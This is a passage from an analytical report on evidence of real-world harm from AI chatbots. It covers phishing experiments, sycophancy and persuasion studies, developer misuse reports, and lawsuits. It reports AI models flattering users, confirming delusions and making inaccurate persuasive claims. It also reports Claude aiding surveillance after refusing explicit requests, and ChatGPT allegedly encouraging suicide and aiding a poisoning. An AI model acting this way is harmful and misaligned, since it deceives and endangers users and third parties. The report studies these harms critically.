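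A click is also several steps away from a loss, and suspicion ratings don't measure those later steps. Suppose 1,000 people receive an email, 100 click, 30 type in their password, and a second login check stops 27 of those. The fraudster gets into three accounts. Without the login check, the fraudster would get into 30, a larger increase than any plausible improvement in the email's wording could produce.

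### Clicks in the field

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment added to a German university's regular phishing training, which covered 7,741 employees. Small open-weight models searched for public information about each target, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email, usually on an academic subject such as a conference.

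| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered. It concludes that personalisation by models almost triples the click rate. But most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they may differ from people who had some. Among the employees with public information who were sent generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup. The average across these subgroups was about 6%, so personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 among comparable people. Part of this increase may be due to the subject of the emails, since one generic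 version was a password reset and the other a survey invitation.

Other conditions probably affected all the rates. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have reduced clicks. It also exempted the emails from its spam filter, although the filter caught only one of 3,949 when the researchers tested it.

The researcher's emails drew clicks at more than twice the rate of the models' emails, but each took seven minutes to write. In the nearly 12 hours needed to write 100 of them, the automated system could produce about 930 on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about three cents each. At the observed rates, those would get around 95 clicks, compared with 24 for the researcher's 100. For a fraudster who wants as many victims as possible, the model is useful mainly because it produces emails quickly and cheaply. Someone trying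 to fool one particular executive would still have done better to write the email personally, at least compared with using the small models tested here.

The field results also complicate the survey's finding about personal detail. About 6% of the employees with the most public information clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The survey participants had supplied accurate details themselves, whereas the models in the field had to find and select them. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and stray from the specific facts.

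A much smaller test, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reported that 54% of recipients clicked, whether the emails were automated or written by human experts, compared with 12% for arbitrary phishing emails. The test had only 101 people in four groups, so the true rate for automated emails could be between about 35% and 72%, and the result does not establish that models match experts. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested roughly 9,000 university employees and found that generated emails did at least as well as those written by communications professionals. It also tracked employees who entered data after clicking, which is closer to measuring loss, but none of these experiments measured stolen money.

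### Advice that takes the user's side

Early research on moral advice focused on inconsistency. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and that people's judgments moved towards whichever answer they had read. More recent research is about sycophancy, a consistent bias towards agreeing with users or flattering them.

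Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models more than 11,000 personal questions and statements. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio, because on general advice questions the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people (39%). The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

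Another set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The rates also leave out responses that neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly declined to. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to the general advice questions counted. The models were plainly more indulgent than people, but the exact size of the gap depends on which posts and responses were included.

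Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, supportive vs critical reply | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
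| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to make amends differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

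The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. Feeling more in the right is also not always bad. The imagined disputes were ones where most people blamed the user, but some participants in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for.

Participants rated the supportive replies higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. A developer that uses such ratings for preference training will tend to make its model more flattering without intending to.

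It is less clear how long these effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's views of how immoral certain acts were, with only about 50 participants. Despite the title, the conversations' overall effect on how severely participants would punish the acts had disappeared two weeks later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. It found that repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot changed how people approached their friends, family and partners. This change may matter more than any single piece of bad advice, because those are the people who might otherwise correct the advice.

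### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, July 2025) reported the largest experiment on AI persuasion up to that time, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

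The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Adapting arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence worked better, making them 27% more persuasive than they were with a basic instruction to persuade. When told to rely on facts and evidence, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model told to give more facts may run out of accurate ones, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones.

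Persuasion also doesn't require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, which is similar to the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Because Llama is open-weight, no provider could monitor such use.

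A change of opinion may not lead to action, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of eight pence.

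The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguments based on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a rise of 19.7 points doesn't mean that a fifth of participants changed their minds.

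*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than a professional canvassing firm at persuading people to give to charity. As in the other persuasion experiments, the result depends on the setting. The petition experiments, for example, paid people to talk to the model, but a campaign would have to get voters to start a conversation and stay in it, which may be harder than persuading them.

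### Harmful outputs with nothing to refuse

Phishing emails break developers' rules more clearly than the other outputs in these experiments, but GPT-4o wrote 1,436 of the 1,440 that Francia and colleagues requested for their survey. A model asked only for a friendly conference invitation may have no reason to refuse, so developers would have to detect the fraud by monitoring accounts.

Most political argument is legitimate, and a model that refused to help speechwriters with it would be over-refusing. False claims conflict with the honesty that OpenAI asks of its models, but detecting them requires checking facts, which a filter for dangerous topics doesn't do.

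Flattery is the hardest of these to handle with refusals. Encouraging someone to forge a signature may well break a rule, but telling a user they were right to ignore a friend's calls usually doesn't. As with health questions, refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy an unregulated category of harm. They recommend that regulators consider requiring tests for it before models are released, and that developers train models for users' long-term interests as well as their immediate satisfaction. Such training would have to reward some answers that users like less.

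## Usage records and developers' misuse reports

Samples of real conversations and reports on misuse are better evidence of what people ask models for outside of tests than benchmarks or trials, because researchers choose the questions in a benchmark and recruit the people in a trial. Researchers and developers sample conversations and count how many have some feature, such as a mention of suicide. Developers also publish reports on accounts they banned for misuse. These reports can describe a case from the first request to the resulting harm, but only the samples can be used to estimate how common something is.

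### What samples of conversations can measure

One public sample, WildChat, was released in 2024 and contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Anyone can relabel the conversations to check a published result. But the people who accepted these terms may differ from other users, since someone using ChatGPT for fraud has good reason to refuse them.

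Developers can draw on all their traffic, but outsiders can't check the results. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on ordinary use. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. The figures are broken down by topic, so they don't show what share of requests broke OpenAI's rules. They do suggest that, because so many people ask ChatGPT for advice, bad advice has many more chances to cause harm than compliance with prohibited requests does.

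### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover two groups of users besides those with possible psychosis or mania. The newsletter Platformer compared the estimates with ChatGPT's total weekly users, who then numbered more than 800 million.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
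| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people may belong in more than one row. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many people in distress would have been in distress anyway.

OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. As with benchmark graders, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly distort the estimate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. The classifier can also miss people who only hint at what they believe. The 560,000 figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

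OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT's responses fell short of its guidelines, and the improvement from a GPT-5 update varied by measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses that met the guidelines in tests rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, an 89% drop in failures, and from 77% to 91% for suicide. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that the update cut failures in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Outside experts who judged responses found a 39% reduction.

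These measures used different conversations and perhaps different older models, so no single cause explains the gaps between them. But a model trained on its developer's guidelines should improve most on tests of those guidelines. The experts' figure is probably a better measure of the quality of the replies.

In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a test of 77 model variants. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by providing anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. These results support OpenAI's claim of improvement, but researchers can't use simulated conversations to update the estimate of how many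 people are affected.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how often a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, or to make judgments and take actions that don't reflect the user's own values. For their study, *Who's in Charge?*, which was led from Anthropic, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from the company's consumer site, all from one week in December 2025.

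A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three risks: distorted beliefs, moral judgments left to the AI, and personal decisions left to the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 also summarized common patterns so the researchers could study them without reading anyone's chats.

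The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, users claimed that officials or colleagues were stalking them, and the model replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The severe rating also covers invented information, a much more ordinary kind of error, so the rate doesn't measure encouraged delusions alone.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these severe cases among them. This may be too low for ChatGPT, because coding is a much smaller share of its use. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, and under 1% of those coding conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health. A model that behaved exactly like Claude could therefore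 produce a higher overall rate if people used it the way they use ChatGPT.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to return and say so.

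The reliability of the rates depends on the classifier. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. Confusing moderate with severe would change the headline rate without lowering the agreement figure. The first screening step matters less, since it kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating.

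Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference for flattering replies in their experiments, and here it appears among people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

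The study left out users with malicious intent, so it can't be used to estimate the harmful share of requests in the harm chain. The main evidence on malicious use is what developers publish about the accounts they ban.

### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

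The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. These recruits, not ChatGPT, produced much of what the centre published. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

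One of these reports described a hoax in Peru. The operators wrote that they had posed as a regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

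OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which ranks the reach of influence campaigns from 1 to 6. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. But the scale doesn't measure how much ChatGPT contributed. A fake email to a school, for example, can be written and sent without a language model. OpenAI also warned that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

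The Iranian campaign relied more on ChatGPT. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though few of them may have seen the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

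Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT had helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. This is the clearest sign of uplift in either campaign, but it is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement. Some of the articles also appeared without an editor's approval, because one of the invented journalists posted in a community section of the American site Daily Kos where staff don't review posts before publication.

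Other campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had less reach. The news site CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for China-linked accounts that posed as Americans opposed to data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Russian campaign as at the low end of level 3. OpenAI has exposed 30 such operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The operators seem to have found it easier to generate text than to find readers. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

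### Data theft and extortion

The damage is easier to see in crimes against companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

One French-speaking operator ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login credentials left in the code. These credentials, and others taken from software developers' accounts, provided the access for most of the confirmed breaches linked to that operator. In one of the more serious attacks, the group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200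 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

Anthropic judges uplift by whether AI made an attack faster, larger or deeper, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without Claude. ShinyHunters and others were stealing data before they had such tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Speeding up known kinds of attack can still add a lot of harm, because a criminal who needs hours for each victim can attack many more companies than one who needs weeks.

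Fraudsters who target individuals also combine AI with older methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some ChatGPT prompts by hand and also ran an automated chatbot to lure victims.

### What the misuse reports leave out

Anthropic writes that the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A reader who took them as typical would overestimate how skilled and ambitious most misusers are.

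The reports also leave out anyone the developer failed to notice. Linvill thinks the Russians were caught partly because they wrote their own reports with ChatGPT. An operator who used it only to correct the grammar of articles would be much harder to spot. One of the ShinyHunters attackers spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the activity would have appeared under a legitimate customer's account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the same people may use several companies' models for different parts of an operation, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

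A developer can also notice a conversation but act on it too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

Developers have no records of how people use models on their own computers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so it stayed in operation after Anthropic banned the consultant from using Claude.

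Developers have their own reasons for publishing some cases and not others. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI raises money for data centres, so it is not neutral when it exposes a foreign campaign against them. Reporting banned accounts also makes the company look vigilant. Still, Anthropic's report includes unflattering details, such as Claude helping with state surveillance over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

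An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. The only case of misuse Anthropic found involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was an illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of cyberattacks. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 launched in June 2026, so people could have misused it for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

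Trends have the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That would be a big improvement in six months, so at least some of the increase is probably real. But Anthropic's classifiers also supply part of the risk score, and changes to them could raise the scores of accounts that behaved no differently.

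### What misusers ask for and what benchmarks test

Guru and colleagues also recorded what the banned accounts used Claude for. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used it to help develop attack tools, mostly malicious software, and 65% used it to help disguise code or files. Only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Four fifths of the accounts used Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents heavy users relative to people who made a single harmful request.

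Few of these activities resemble a benchmark prompt, and many of the requests in the misuse reports would be unremarkable from somebody else.

| Case | What people asked the model to do | Who might honestly ask for the same |
|---|---|---|
| Russian influence campaign | Write reports to superiors | Any office worker |
| Iranian influence campaign | Polish articles and draft pitches | A freelance journalist |
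| ShinyHunters | Explain unfamiliar systems and build tools to export data | A software engineer |
| Mali surveillance platform | Design and write software | A telecoms contractor |

Refusal training stopped some openly harmful requests. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked Claude for propaganda and profiles of individuals. It refused the explicit requests but went on to help them build many of their surveillance tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target.

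These cases support the critics who call benchmark prompts too blunt. Often the user never mentions the purpose and asks only for code, a translation or a summary. Blunt tests still matter for subjects such as chemical weapons, where harm would be rare but severe.

A test closer to the reported cases would spread a whole project over many sessions and measure how much of it gets done before the model or the provider's monitoring intervenes. The provider would also need a way to connect those sessions. OpenAI already carries short notes about suicide and violence from one conversation to the next, and said in May 2026 that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

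## Case reports, lawsuits and incident counts

Unlike usage records, lawsuits start from what happened to someone, usually a death, an illness or a crime, and work back to what the chatbot wrote. They describe individual harm in more detail than any other evidence. But a complaint is one side's account, and its claims about the chatbot are allegations until a court tests them. The four main cases below all concern OpenAI's ChatGPT.

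### Two suits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out his allegations. GPT-4o advised him to stay at home and limit his movement after he had dizzy spells in 2025. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with blood clots in his lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them.

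Winters alleges that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a medical professional but eventually stopped. He claims that even after his hospital stay, it urged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended. Researchers have measured a similar decline in long conversations, which makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. Winters wants damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. Such an order could backfire if the chatbot stopped replying without first telling the person to call an ambulance.

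The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died earlier in the year, sued OpenAI and Altman in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication and that she followed it until she was taking none. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their argument that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

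In this account, there was no safeguard to send such a patient back to a doctor. A filter for dangerous topics would probably not have helped, because patients do sometimes come off these drugs under supervision, and a schedule for doing so looks like ordinary medical information.

Other plaintiffs describe similar advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a Washington man who says ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was later hospitalized with mental health problems.

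### A suit over a teenager's suicide

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him when he wrote about his mental health. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), which gives the family's side, alleges that ChatGPT also encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it.

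The model was GPT-4o, which the family says OpenAI released too quickly. The family wants age checks, parental controls, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safety training could weaken in long conversations, and has since introduced parental controls.

In a later suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises the claim). Because he survived, lawyers can ask him what he believed before the conversations and why he acted as he did, which is impossible in the case of Adam Raine, who died.

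### An alleged murder plan

James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's suspicions about him as their marriage broke down, then helped her plan to poison him. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o.

Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that Gates fell violently ill in 2025 and months later found a handwritten note that listed substances and included a reminder to "clear all convos". According to the complaint, his wife had told ChatGPT she was asking about a poison because he might use it on her. Screenshots reportedly show the chatbot giving her information that would help a poisoner and assuring her that she was asking one question "for exactly the right reason".

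If the screenshots are genuine, refusal training failed in a way OpenAI conceded was possible, in its example of a thief who poses as a shopkeeper. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police, but it is unclear from this whether its monitoring noticed the conversations before Gates did.

Police charged the man's wife with attempted murder, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and it has not been established that anyone poisoned him. The alleged victim is alive, but Tom's Guide counts the case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years.

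### Suits by states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It contrasts OpenAI's advertisements, which show ChatGPT helping to run farms and manage people's health, with examples of false and conspiratorial answers. Some of those answers come from a review of 47,000 conversations, and a few quotations from a collection that large show that such answers occur, but not how often.

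On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that all eight allege OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI, which goes well beyond the harms they allege.

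OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wanted rules for the whole industry (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November. KSBY News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that this suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

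Ten states and the Canadian province of British Columbia have now sued, and Platformer counts dozens of private suits. These numbers measure legal pressure better than harm. The states make similar allegations and may be relying on some of the same incidents, so their suits are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### What a court has to find

The plaintiffs use several legal theories, which require different kinds of proof.

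| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair practices | The company misled or mistreated consumers | Florida, the eight states |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with public health or safety | Florida, California |
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused an injury | Winters |
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused an injury | Wan |

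A state can usually win a deception case without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, so states have good reason to prefer consumer law. But even if the states won every deception claim, we would learn little about how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

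Private plaintiffs have to prove causation. In California, where all four families or individuals sued, the usual test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, so OpenAI's point that a chatbot is not the whole story is not a complete defence. But conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

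Each case has at least two causal links, and a plaintiff can lose on either.

| Case | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| Winters | Without the advice, he would have moved more or seen a doctor sooner | That would have prevented or limited the clots |
| Wan | Without the schedule, she would have kept taking the drug | Stopping it contributed to her death |
| Raine | The conversations changed what Adam decided or was able to do | He would otherwise have survived |
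| Gates | Somebody poisoned him | ChatGPT's answers made this possible or more likely |

Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether another person's free choice broke the chain of causation. These questions matter most in cases of suicide and violence. According to Daily Pioneer, chatbot companies deny direct responsibility for their users' crimes and argue that chatbot output is protected speech, outside product liability law. Bloomberg Government reports that the judge in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI rejected the free-speech argument and let most of the family's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

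The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", also fits poorly with statistical evidence. Suppose that a chatbot multiplies the risk of some harm by R. If it only ever adds cases, the share of cases among its users that would not have happened without it is

(R − 1) / R

This share exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. Suppose R is 1.5 and 300 users come to harm. About 100 of them would not have been harmed without the chatbot, but each of the 300 has only a one in three chance of being one of them. The company would win all 300 cases on the statistics alone. Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about their own case, and the transcript is usually the best they have.

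### Terrorism cases and incident databases

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark pilot described earlier, also tracks real incidents. In July 2026 its tracker listed more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker includes only public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, according to the announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress.

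That rule excludes attackers who just happened to use a chatbot, which makes the tracker more informative than a list of every mention of AI in a terrorism trial. But the rule doesn't require that the chatbot's help made a difference, so if an attacker asked one question that a search engine could have answered, then killed 20 people, the total would rise by 20. A few large attacks could account for most of the 70 deaths.

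The tracker must also miss some cases, because police may never recover a plotter's chats and prosecutors may not mention them. Hadley, who directs the organisation, notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. The count is good evidence that terrorists have used chatbots in real plots, but a poor measure of how many deaths would have been avoided without chatbots.

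The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader monitor based on news reports. It separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which harm could happen. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) counts as an incident because the news article behind it linked chatbots to attacks that killed people. The entry describes the AI's role as "pivotal", but the monitor labels the summary as AI-generated, and a news report of a link is weak evidence that the attacks would have failed without AI.

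One OECD entry can also cover several attacks, while Tech Against Terrorism counts individual cases. Adding the two totals would count some attacks twice. A rise in either total could mean more harm, more journalists asking about chatbots, or more people using them.

### How many deaths would happen anyway

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In any group that large, many people will die by suicide whether or not chatbots exist. Assume an annual rate of 10 per 100,000, which is close to the world average:

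1.2 billion × 10 / 100,000 = 120,000 deaths a year

That is about 2,300 a week. The real figure could be considerably higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age, wealth and health. If even 1 in 20 of these people had told ChatGPT about their distress, there would be 6,000 deaths a year preceded by such a conversation, even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them.

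A chatbot could also prevent some deaths, for example by persuading someone to call a helpline. The table shows three invented possibilities.

| Scenario | Deaths added | Deaths prevented | Total deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Prevents more than it adds | 1,200 | 3,600 | 117,600 |
| Adds more than it prevents | 3,600 | 1,200 | 122,400 |

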